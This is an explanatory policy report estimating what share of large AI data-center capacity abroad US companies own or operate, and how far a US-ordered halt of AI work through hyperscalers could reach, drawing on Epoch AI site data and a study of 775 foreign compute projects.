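# How much large-scale AI computing capacity outside the United States is owned or run by US companies

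## Background: AI data centers, the companies that run them, and the idea of halting AI through those companies

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialized chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centers. The United States has more of the largest AI data centers than any other country, and US companies also own or run many of those abroad. The US government might therefore be able to slow or stop AI work abroad by giving orders to these companies. How much work would stop depends on how much of the computing capacity abroad they own or run, since other operators could carry on.

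### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, mostly multiplications and additions. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual terms for the larger units. A node is a single computer, which may hold several AI chips. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work together on one task, and a data center is the facility that houses clusters and supplies what they need, such as power and cooling.

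A data center can be a whole campus. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of the largest sites, counts several buildings as one data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) and have the same hardware owner or facility operator.

Developers need so many chips mainly because of training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data until the model performs well. Heim and colleagues calculated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, assuming the chips run at 34 percent of their top speed. A single chip would need nearly 15,000 years. The chips also have to exchange results throughout the run, which, with 2024 technology, meant putting them in the same place.

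Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing power than training one. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few GPUs. Stopping training therefore means dealing with a fairly small number of very large sites, whereas a model that already exists can run in a great many places. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, warns that training may not stay this concentrated. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small clusters, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

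### Measuring size

Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them is misleading. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents instead. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit computing speed of an Nvidia H100, about 2 quadrillion operations per second. (Eight-bit numbers are low-precision numbers, and most leading training runs appear to use them.) A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit measures theoretical peak speed, two clusters with the same rating can perform differently in practice. Epoch AI gives this warning about Huawei's chips in particular.

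The other common measure is electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Power figures for data centers can refer either to IT power, which is what the computing hardware can draw, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead and is typically 20 to 50 percent higher.

The ratio of computing speed to power varies between data centers. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data center, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.8 million per gigawatt, because Amazon fills its data centers with its own Trainium chips, while the owner of Colossus 2 mainly uses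 Nvidia's. Ranking sites by power therefore gives a different order than ranking them by computing speed.

Outsiders can usually estimate power more easily than they can count chips. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts find the cooling equipment on satellite images, count the units and their fans, and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove, which gives the IT power. To estimate the number of chips, they divide the IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the server need, using the type of chip that the owner was probably installing at the time. The estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so a site listed at 100 megawatts could easily have 75 or 135.

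### Who runs the data centers

In its cost model, Epoch AI assumes about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, two thirds of it for servers and networking. Few organizations can spend that much. They fall into four groups, based on whether they could obey or ignore an American order.

Hyperscalers are the largest US technology companies that build computing capacity worldwide: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. This is the standard American list, though Heim and colleagues use the word more loosely and include Apple and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. All of the five except Meta have large businesses renting out computing capacity. Several also train their own models, and Google and Meta use a lot of AI computing to rank advertisements and other content. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost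 all the capacity they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. An order to a few companies that rent out capacity would therefore also affect developers that own little hardware. SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, is an important US owner but not a hyperscaler. Its two Colossus sites are in Tennessee, so the US government would not need an intermediary abroad to reach them.

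Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active capacity according to Epoch AI. Others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are dozens more. CoreWeave is American, while Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam. Neoclouds compete with the hyperscalers, but Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers.

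State-backed operators run AI computing capacity with money or sponsorship from a non-US government. Nvidia markets to such projects under the label "sovereign AI", and they accounted for around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects, although the label suggests government ownership. A single firm can be both a neocloud and state-backed, so dividing the market into these categories is partly a matter of judgment.

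Chinese operators form a separate group because the US government has the least influence over them. The group consists of mainland Chinese companies, whether or not the Chinese state has a stake in them. They use chips from the American designers Nvidia and AMD, as well as Huawei's Ascend chips. Most of the computing capacity they own is probably in China. They also rent capacity in other countries, which Epoch AI assigns to the company that rents it out in its ownership figures.

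### Compute providers as intermediaries

The idea that governments could regulate AI through the suppliers of computing power is older than any plan for a halt. Heim and colleagues described it in detail in 2024. They call these suppliers "compute providers", a term that includes companies supplying only their own internal laboratories. They model the approach on industries such as banking and air travel, where governments already use private companies in this way. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments, and airlines have to check passengers and refuse to board some of them. Compute providers suit this role because there are few of them and very few of their customers use enough capacity to train a leading model.

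Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers. As a securer, a provider protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it records who its customers are and how much computing they use, and it already collects much of this information for billing. As a verifier, it checks a customer's identity and whether the work on its machines matches what the customer has declared. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws a customer's access to its machines.

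A halt would rely mainly on providers to enforce it. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off whole accounts as "highly feasible", since providers control the hardware both physically and through software and already cut off accounts routinely. Providers can't currently cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Their task would therefore depend heavily on how an order was worded. If the government wanted all AI work stopped, providers could close every relevant account. If it wanted to stop only large training runs and leave hospitals and banks with the models they use, providers would also have to keep records and verify what customers were doing. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference using data they already have, but they note that a developer could try to avoid detection by splitting a run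 among several providers.

A general halt would go well beyond what Heim and colleagues proposed, which was routine oversight with penalties for customers who break the rules. When Google trains a model in its own data center, there is also no outside customer to cut off, a difficulty for a halt that their banking comparison obscures. They want the rules to cover internal use too, but a company would be less reliable at enforcing an order against its own laboratory than against a client.

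Cloud services have one clear advantage over chip sales as a means of control. Heim and Egan observe in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export rules govern where a chip first goes but don't directly control where its buyer sends it next. A cloud provider keeps the chip and can restrict access by country at any time. It therefore makes a large difference to a halt whether an American company sold the chips in a foreign data center or still runs them.

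### A halt through the hyperscalers

A hyperscaler-based halt is a US government order to the hyperscalers to stop specified AI work at all their sites, at home and abroad. Most writing about stopping AI discusses a treaty instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so enforcement has to be global. It also acknowledges that, as of mid-2025, the United States and China were not worried enough to agree to a halt. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), such proposals rely either on sanctions and the United Nations Security Council or on each country holding keys to the others' AI infrastructure, which it could withhold to shut that infrastructure down. A US order to the five hyperscalers would not need other countries' agreement,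 but it would bind only those companies.

There is a partial precedent for halting AI through US companies. On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers, although it disagreed with the decision. The directive left the data centers running, so it is weak evidence about how a hyperscaler would respond to an order to stop work at a site in another country. It does show that a letter to an American company can lead to users worldwide losing access to a model within hours.

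The US government has authority over data centers on its own soil, but to halt AI even there, it would depend heavily on the companies that run them. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off a data center's electricity to stop an AI system, and that backup power might keep the site running anyway. In practice, the operator has to shut the facility down, and a court order is the realistic way to compel an operator that refuses. US officials cannot direct another country's courts or electricity grid. Unless the host government helps, they would have to act mainly through the company that runs the site, and whether US law can compel that company to act abroad is a further legal question.

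The effect of a hyperscaler-based halt abroad depends on how much of the AI computing capacity outside the United States the hyperscalers control. Nobody publishes this share directly, and existing figures can't simply be used in its place. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that the five hyperscalers own over 70 percent of AI computing capacity worldwide, but that estimate combines US and foreign sites. In an invented example, the world has 100 units of capacity, of which hyperscalers own 70, and 25 of the 100 are outside the United States. If the hyperscalers have 50 of their units in the United States, they own 20 of the 25 foreign units, or 80 percent. If they have 60 there, they own 10 of the 25, or 40 percent. Their global share is the same in both cases, but a halt would leave 5 foreign units running in the first case and 15 in the second.

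Working out how much AI computing capacity abroad belongs to US companies requires knowing both the owner and the location of each large group of chips. Epoch AI's ownership data come from chip sales, company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and as of early 2026 the project did not try to identify the country where the chips were. Its separate database of data centers records locations, but as of December 3, 2026 it covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of its entries were American. Small sites are easy to miss, and many foreign authorities publish fewer building permits than American ones do. The deals that decide which AI company uses a site, and how much of it, are often secret. A site's location doesn't reveal who uses it either, because customers can use many of these machines remotely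 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

Policy could also change the share. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He also said his administration would not allow a proposed data center in Finland (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details of the tax and said he had not yet discussed it with his officials. He said he wanted to keep data centers and jobs in the United States and preserve its lead over China. If American companies built less abroad and local or Chinese companies built in their place, a later order from Washington would stop a smaller part of the world's AI work.

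## What counts as frontier-scale, and when a foreign site counts as American

Any figure for the American share of AI capacity abroad depends on how large a data center must be to count and what makes it American. For the same handful of sites, different definitions can change the share from zero to most of the total.

### A moving threshold

In September 2024, Colossus 1 in Memphis had 100,000 H100 chips, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's list of data centers as of September 4, 2026. It was then one of the largest AI data centers in the world. A site of that size has less than 7 percent of the current AI compute (the computing capacity of specialized AI chips) of Colossus 2, in the same city.

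A threshold set as a fixed number of chips or megawatts therefore goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for AI compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Power grows more slowly because newer chips do more calculations per watt. A chip threshold and a megawatt threshold that matched in 2024 would no longer match today.

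One way to avoid this problem is to define a frontier-scale site as a data center with at least a tenth of the AI compute of the largest one operating at the time. Epoch AI puts the largest of the 99 sites on its newest list, Colossus 2, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, so the threshold is now about 147,500. It was about 10,000 in September 2024.

The one-tenth threshold is a convention. Work that keeps the largest site busy for three months would take a site at the threshold two and a half years. The record for AI compute at a single site doubles every seven months, so a site at the threshold has about as much as the record holder had 23 months earlier. Even so, it could complete the 90-day training run that Heim and colleagues used as their example in about 37 days at the same efficiency. A government that expected better algorithms to make smaller sites dangerous would choose a lower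 fraction.

Because the threshold is relative, a site can fall below it without losing any chips. In an earlier edition of the list, with 96 sites, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, which made the threshold about 111,000. Three foreign sites were frontier-scale by that figure but no longer are, because SpaceXAI added chips in Tennessee and so raised the threshold: Google's at Waltham Cross, north of London (124,000), the Bayin campus of the Chinese data center company VNET (123,000) and Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia (117,000).

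The choice of unit also affects which sites count. If the threshold were a tenth of Colossus 2's power, or about 125 megawatts, three Chinese sites would pass: Horinger (242 megawatts), Bayin (221) and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei (169). Waltham Cross, with 88 megawatts, would fail, even though it has slightly more AI compute than any of them. AI compute is the better basis for the threshold because it more closely reflects how much AI work a site can do, which is what matters for a halt.

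The threshold may now rise more slowly. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecast that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so until then the threshold depends mainly on how much Colossus 2 grows. If the record capacity doubled twice more, the threshold would rise to about 590,000 H100-equivalents.

### A tally of foreign sites

The September list includes 47 sites in the United States and eight abroad with planned sizes of up to about 505,000 H100-equivalents. Seven of the eight foreign sites were operating. The table below adds a larger foreign site, the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, whose chip owner is unknown. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists it at 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 megawatts, which made it the largest foreign site by power in the 96-site edition. The tally is a sample and is least complete for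 the largest sites. It leaves out DayOne's other Malaysian campus at Kempas, any other foreign site planned to exceed about 505,000 H100-equivalents, and everything Epoch AI added after early September.

The table groups the eight sites by the kind of company that owns the chips, because the list has no separate entry for the company that runs them. Capacity is in thousands of H100-equivalents, with the number of sites in parentheses.

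| Smallest site counted | Hyperscalers | US neoclouds | Other neoclouds | Chinese operators | Owner unknown | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 208 (2) | 51 (1) | 46 (1) | 272 (3) | 584 (1) | 22–73% |
| 50 | 208 (2) | 51 (1) | 0 | 240 (2) | 584 (1) | 24–78% |
| 100 | 124 (1) | 0 | 0 | 240 (2) | 584 (1) | 13–75% |
| 147.5 (current threshold) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 584 (1) | 0–100% |

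The hyperscaler sites are Waltham Cross and one at Batam in Indonesia, where Oracle is the likely owner. CoreWeave has the American neocloud site, in Norway, and Firmus has the other, in Melbourne. No state-backed operator appears. The lower end of each range is the figure if a non-US company owns Nusajaya's chips, and the upper end is the figure if a US company does.

Whether the American share rises or falls with the threshold depends almost entirely on Nusajaya. Without it, the share is 45 percent at the lowest cutoff, 52 percent at the next and 34 percent at 100,000, and no sites are left above the current threshold. If a US company owns the Nusajaya chips, the share stays near three quarters at the first three cutoffs and rises to 100 percent at the current threshold. If not, the share at the current threshold is zero. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the biggest foreign sites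 are generally more or less American than smaller ones.

New sites will soon change the bottom row. Analysts expect a site at Narvik in Norway to reach 265,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with the British neocloud Nscale as the likely owner and Microsoft as the likely user. Counting it as foreign-owned would cut the upper end of that row from 100 to 69 percent. Stargate UAE, a far larger site in Abu Dhabi, has a similar split. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names the Emirati company G42 as the likely chip owner and OpenAI as the user.

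### What the list leaves out

According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI's list covered 13 large sites at its launch in November 2025, all in the US, with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Coverage reached 26 percent by the end of March 2026, and in September Epoch AI put it at 44 percent across 86 sites. These percentages also depend on Epoch AI's estimate of the worldwide total, which it derives from chip sales.

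In early September the listed sites had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents in operation. If that was 44 percent of the total, roughly 18 million more were at unlisted sites, about 15 times the combined capacity of the eight foreign sites. Much of this unlisted capacity is probably in the United States or at sites far below the threshold, but if even a small part is abroad, it could greatly change the shares in the table.

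The gaps also depend on how Epoch AI finds sites. It uses company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and sometimes finds sites by accident. While searching for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, analysts came across others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts quickly recognized Amazon's data centers in Mississippi because they had seen similar ones in Indiana, and they have had more practice with American companies than with others. In China, operators often put a building over the substation, which hides one of the features analysts look for.

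Some gaps would lower the American count instead. A standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it is easy to overlook because it has no obvious cooling fans outside. The tally includes no Amazon sites. Epoch AI also leaves out most facilities that opened before 2024, which probably excludes some older hyperscaler sites that now hold AI chips. But it accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, to make its coverage more even. It isn't clear which of these effects is strongest.

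Other public lists have similar problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that they vary in completeness and accuracy, and recommends satellite images as an independent check. These images show buildings and cooling equipment well but are much less useful for identifying whose chips are inside.

Errors in estimated size matter most near the threshold. If the three sites that recently fell below it were 1.4 times as large as listed, which is within Epoch AI's usual margin of error, they would have between 164,000 and 173,000 H100-equivalents, and all would qualify. Anywhere from one to four of the eight sites could therefore be frontier-scale. Guesses about the type of chip add more error, especially at sites whose owner is unknown.

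Opening dates are often estimates as well. In April 2026, four of Nusajaya's ten listed buildings looked mostly complete but were still under construction. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity, and counted them as operating from October 2. These four buildings account for 302,000 of the campus's 584,000 H100-equivalents. If they are late, Nusajaya is still above the threshold, but the upper ends of the ranges in the table are too high.

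### Layers of control

Even a perfect list of sites would not settle which ones are American, because several companies usually share control of a data center. At CoreWeave's site in Norway, a fairly simple case, the Norwegian company Bulk Infrastructure provides the building, CoreWeave owns the chips, and Nvidia designed them. OpenAI may be the customer, but Epoch AI marks this as speculative.

A site has six layers that are useful to separate: the land and building, the power supply, legal ownership of the chips, operation of the cluster, tenancy (the right to use the capacity in return for rent) and the origin of the chips. The table below applies them to an invented campus in Portugal with 100 megawatts of IT power and a different party at each layer.

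| Layer | Party in the example | What that party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | US property company | End the lease or lock the doors, subject to contracts and Portuguese courts |
| Power | Portuguese utility | Cut the supply, though backup generators might keep the site running |
| Title to the chips | Emirati investment fund | Sell or move the chips, or replace the operator |
| Operation of the cluster | US cloud company for 75 MW, Portuguese company for 25 MW | Stop work or close accounts almost at once |
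| Tenancy | US AI developer for 40 MW, European customers for 60 MW | Stop its own work |
| Origin of the chips | US chip designer | Refuse to sell more |

How much of this campus counts as American depends on which role is used to classify it. Counting by owner gives zero, because the fund holds title to every chip. Counting by operator gives 75 megawatts, and counting by tenant gives 40. If any US role is enough, the figure is 100 megawatts, because the property company and the chip designer are both American.

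Which of these answers to use depends on who receives the order and over what period its effect is measured. Suppose the US developer rents all its capacity from the US cloud company. An order to the cloud company would stop 75 megawatts, including 35 that European customers use. An order to the developer alone would stop 40, which the cloud company could then rent to others. The owner matters later, because the Emirati fund would still own the chips after an order to the cloud company and could hire another operator to restart them. The operator count is therefore a guide to how much capacity would stop at first, but the owner count is needed to judge how much would stay stopped.

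For a halt, it makes sense to count capacity as within American reach if a US company owns or operates the chips, and to track tenants separately. The remainder is foreign capacity that US companies neither own nor operate, which is 25 megawatts in the example. This rule is somewhat generous in what it counts as American, since it includes the 75 megawatts that the fund might later recover.

The tenant rule is hard to apply because Epoch AI names a user at only four of the eight foreign sites in the tally and marks three of those names as speculative. Tenants can also change quickly, so a count by tenant can soon be out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all the capacity at Colossus 1 within the month, while SpaceXAI remained the owner.

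If any US role made a site American, 79 percent of the capacity in the tally would count, a large share that reveals little. It would include Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, because analysts think Alibaba uses Nvidia chips there. Only the Huawei and VNET sites, which use Huawei's Ascend chips, would count as foreign. The rule would also cover most of the projects that governments support to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security, finds that most of these projects still rely heavily on foreign technology, mostly American. That reliance gives Washington influence over what they can build next, but much less over machines already running.

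The owner rule also has problems. The list gives Cipher Mining as the owner of the Barber Lake site in Texas, but Cipher's contract there is to host equipment for another company, Fluidstack. Analysts believe the chips will be Google TPUs, and Anthropic is the user. Hosting contracts normally cover the building and power, so Cipher may well be the landlord rather than the owner of the chips. A count that relies on these labels needs checking site by site, at least for the largest sites.

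### Which companies are American

A company based in one country can operate in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data center capacity, and records whether a country takes part in each through companies headquartered there, activity on its territory, or both. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of the 137 has production or operations on Swiss soil. Vietnam takes part in one element through its companies and four through activity on its territory.

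The distinction fits data centers well. The Waltham Cross data center has a headquarters link to the United States, through Google, and a territorial link to Britain. A US order would go through Google, and the British government could help or obstruct it because the site is in Britain. Liu and Turobov warn that neither link alone establishes government control. Their counts can't be used to measure capacity, because companies that supply the same element are counted as one position, whatever their size.

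For a halt, the location of the parent company's headquarters is the more useful test of nationality, because Washington would send its order there. Foreign subsidiaries should therefore count with their parents. Companies often hold data centers abroad through subsidiaries registered in the host country, so if registration decided nationality, much of the hyperscalers' foreign capacity would not count as American. The same test must also apply to foreign companies operating in the United States. Core42, which leases two buildings in New York State from the US company TeraWulf, is Emirati because its parent, G42, is Emirati. Its chips there are still not foreign capacity, because they are on American soil, where the US government can reach them directly.

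A subsidiary is subject to the law of the country where it operates, and a court there could order it to keep a site running. A halt is therefore less certain to succeed, but the subsidiary still counts as American.

Joint ventures are harder to classify. Suppose a US cloud company and a local telephone company each own half of a 100-megawatt venture. Dividing the capacity by shareholding gives 50 American megawatts, but a US government order would probably stop either all 100 or none, depending on which partner runs the machines. It is better to assign the whole site to the partner that operates it, and to mark it as uncertain if the contract is secret. The partners' roles may not be settled before a site opens. For Stargate UAE, Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements may allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, so the chips could have an Emirati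 owner, an American owner, or both.

A US landlord that only rents out space should not make a site American. It might be able to lock the doors or switch off the power, but that would break the lease, and the tenant could go to a local court. It also has no access to the software that assigns work to the chips. Epoch AI often distinguishes landlords from owners too. At three campuses near Richmond, Virginia, it names QTS as the landlord but lists the owner as undisclosed. A foreign landlord doesn't make a site foreign either. CoreWeave's chips in Bulk's Norwegian building count as American, and the chips at Nusajaya would too if a US company turns out to own them. If a landlord also manages the machines for its tenants, it is an operator, and its nationality counts.

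## Counting foreign data centers by the nationality of their operator

Measuring the US share of foreign capacity requires finding the data centers, identifying who runs each one and estimating its size. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this for 775 data center projects outside the United States and finds that US companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. Researchers at Oxford instead recorded where nine cloud companies offer AI chips to customers. Neither group measured AI compute directly, because companies rarely publish the number of chips at a site.

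### How the study found and classified its projects

Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries in the second and third quarters of 2024 and found projects in 123. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", giving data centers, supercomputers, sovereign clouds and partnerships with large companies as examples. If Perplexity gave no clear result, they searched Google and industry databases themselves. They recorded 26 variables for each project, mostly from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed every entry by hand.

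The wording of the question probably affected the results. "Sovereign compute" usually means capacity that a government wants under national control, so the search could easily have missed ordinary private data centers, including those run by US companies. But asking about partnerships with large companies may have brought up more American projects.

A project in the study can be a data center, a supercomputer or a computing cloud, either in operation or only planned, and a single entry may cover several facilities. Together the projects represent $360 billion of investment. Richardson and colleagues consider the data most applicable to projects announced between 2020 and 2024.

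The researchers counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center's operations or provided cloud services there. They started with a list of well-known companies that they treated as operators by default. Ten are American, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM, Equinix, Dell and VMware; twelve are Chinese, including Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance; and four are from other countries. The researchers then checked each case and excluded any company that had supplied only money or hardware.

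Richardson and colleagues used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity because the number of chips was not public for most projects. This assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing everywhere. They mention bulk discounts and differences in construction wages as possible sources of error.

Differences in what announced sums include may matter more. At Epoch AI's assumed cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, an AI data center with 100 megawatts of IT power costs about $3.8 billion, two thirds of it for servers and networking. A landlord that supplied only the building and power might announce $1.3 billion. Measured by investment value, its site would look a third as large as an identical one whose owner announced the full cost. Hyperscalers generally buy their own servers, so this could inflate the American share. The method also counts spending on ordinary servers the same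 as spending on AI chips.

### The American share of projects and of investment

US companies operate a far smaller share of projects than their share of investment. The table gives Richardson and colleagues' results, rounded to the nearest percent. "Domestic" companies are from the country where the project is, but Chinese companies have their own row, even for projects in China.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
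|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The AI columns cover projects that the original sources described as having AI applications. The label therefore depends partly on how journalists and press offices wrote about a project.

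The row for other foreign companies looks odd because they have 12 percent of the 775 projects, or about 93, but their share of the $360 billion rounds to zero. That is at most $1.8 billion, or an average of less than $20 million per project. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the investment value of many projects. Many of the projects in this row probably have no dollar figure, so they add to the number of projects but not to the total value. If American cloud companies publicize their spending more than smaller operators do, the 48 percent is too high.

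The American and Chinese projects are mostly in different countries. US companies account for all the investment with a known American or Chinese operator in 26 countries, and Chinese companies do in eight others. The 26 include much of Europe and the Americas and some of the Middle East, while the eight are mainly in Africa and South Asia. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia have both American and Chinese projects. A US order would therefore affect some countries much more than others. It might reach very little in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, where large investments have no identified American or Chinese operator.

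US companies have some role, such as owner, sponsor or hardware supplier, in projects that account for 68 percent of the total value and 93 percent of the AI value. Every AI project for which GPU information was available used American-designed GPUs. These figures help explain why export controls on chips reach so far, but they overstate how much a halt could stop.

### The projects with no known operator

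Projects worth about $130 billion, or 36 percent of the study's total, have no identified operator. The American share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 48 percent, if US companies run none of these projects, to 84 percent, if they run all of them.

One way to estimate the US share is to count only projects with a known operator. These make up 64 percent of the total value, and US companies operate 48 percent of the total, so the US share of these projects is 75 percent. Richardson and colleagues point out that planned projects often have no announced operator yet, so the 48 percent figure may understate the American role in data centers that already exist.

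The 75 percent figure is probably too high because American projects are easier to assign. When Microsoft announces a data center, the announcement names the company, which is also on the researchers' default list. A regional company building for an undisclosed customer is much harder to classify. If US companies ran half as large a share of the unassigned value as they do of the assigned value, their overall share would be about 62 percent. But some of the undisclosed customers may well be hyperscalers.

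The study by Richardson and colleagues gives little reason to think that US companies run a larger share of AI capacity abroad than of data centers in general. US companies operate 56 percent of AI projects by value, compared with 48 percent of all projects, and Richardson and colleagues conclude that American operators are especially prominent in AI. But fewer of the AI projects lack an assigned operator. When only projects with an assigned operator are counted, the US share is 75 percent both for AI projects (56 of 75 percentage points) and for all projects. Depending on who operates the rest, the US share of all AI projects could be anywhere from 56 to 81 percent.

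### From 48 percent abroad to 76 percent worldwide

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over, either because it is on American soil or because an American company runs it. They take 54 percent as the share located in the United States, which leaves 46 percent abroad, and assume that US companies operate 48 percent of that:

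0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

With the 56 percent for AI projects, the result is 80 percent. Richardson and colleagues call these rough initial estimates and note that a legal claim over a data center is not the same as actual control.

Data centers in the United States account for 54 of the 76 percentage points, so the total changes fairly little when the foreign share changes. The capacity that would keep running after a halt changes much more proportionally. The table below keeps the 54 percent fixed and varies the share of foreign capacity that US companies operate. The 33 and 58 percent rows come from a correction for China, explained below.

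| US companies' share of foreign capacity | American reach worldwide | Remainder, as a share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 69% | 31% |
| 48% | 76% | 24% |
| 58% | 81% | 19% |
| 84% | 93% | 7% |

From the first row to the last, American reach grows by about a third and the remainder shrinks by about three quarters. An error that barely affects the paper's headline figure could therefore matter a great deal for a halt.

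#### The 54 percent in the United States

The 54 percent comes from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025). Synergy, a market research firm, analyzed the data centers of 19 large cloud and internet companies as of the end of 2024. It measured the data centers' power capacity in megawatts, not their AI chips, and included power for ordinary servers that run websites, store files or host games. The figure also leaves out most of the world's data centers. In early 2025, large cloud and internet companies had 44 percent of total data center capacity, according to TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. The rest belonged to companies that rent out space and to businesses with their own data centers.

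For data centers in general, 54 percent is probably close to correct. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (July 2026) predicted that the United States would keep well over half of all data center capacity for the next five years.

For AI, the American share is probably higher. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit the Thousand Mark* (2024) put the US share of the large companies' capacity at 51 percent at the end of 2023. Its *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) put the share at 55 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and attributes the recent increase to AI. If 70 percent of AI compute were in the United States and US companies still operated 48 percent of the rest, 84 percent would be either in the United States or run by US companies abroad. Estimating the real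 figure requires data on the location of AI chips, which Epoch AI has begun to collect.

#### Missing projects in China

The study's coverage of China is thin. Synergy Research Group puts China at about a third of the large companies' capacity outside the United States, or roughly 15 percent of the world total. In the 775-project sample, Chinese companies operate projects worth only 5 percent of the total value, including about 1 percent outside China. Richardson and colleagues say their figures probably understate what Chinese companies run. Some governments deliberately underreport sensitive projects, especially supercomputers, and the researchers found gaps particularly in the data on China.

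As a rough correction, suppose that China has a third of foreign capacity and that Chinese companies run all of it. Chinese companies' projects in China make up about 4 percent of the sample's value. US companies operate 50 to 88 percent of the rest by value, depending on who runs the unassigned projects. If that range holds for the two thirds of foreign capacity outside China, US companies would operate 33 to 58 percent of all foreign capacity.

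This correction assumes that all the other projects in the sample are outside China, and it measures capacity in megawatts. China's share of AI compute may well be smaller than its share of megawatts, because US export controls limit the chips its companies can buy. In that case, the American share would be higher. But if Chinese companies run nearly a third of foreign capacity, the American share can't be much more than two thirds, and the 75 percent for projects with a known operator is too high for foreign capacity as a whole.

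#### Plans counted with working data centers

Synergy counts data centers in operation and says it discounts inflated marketing claims. But the 48 percent figure includes planned projects at their announced value. The formula therefore multiplies existing capacity by a percentage based partly on planned projects.

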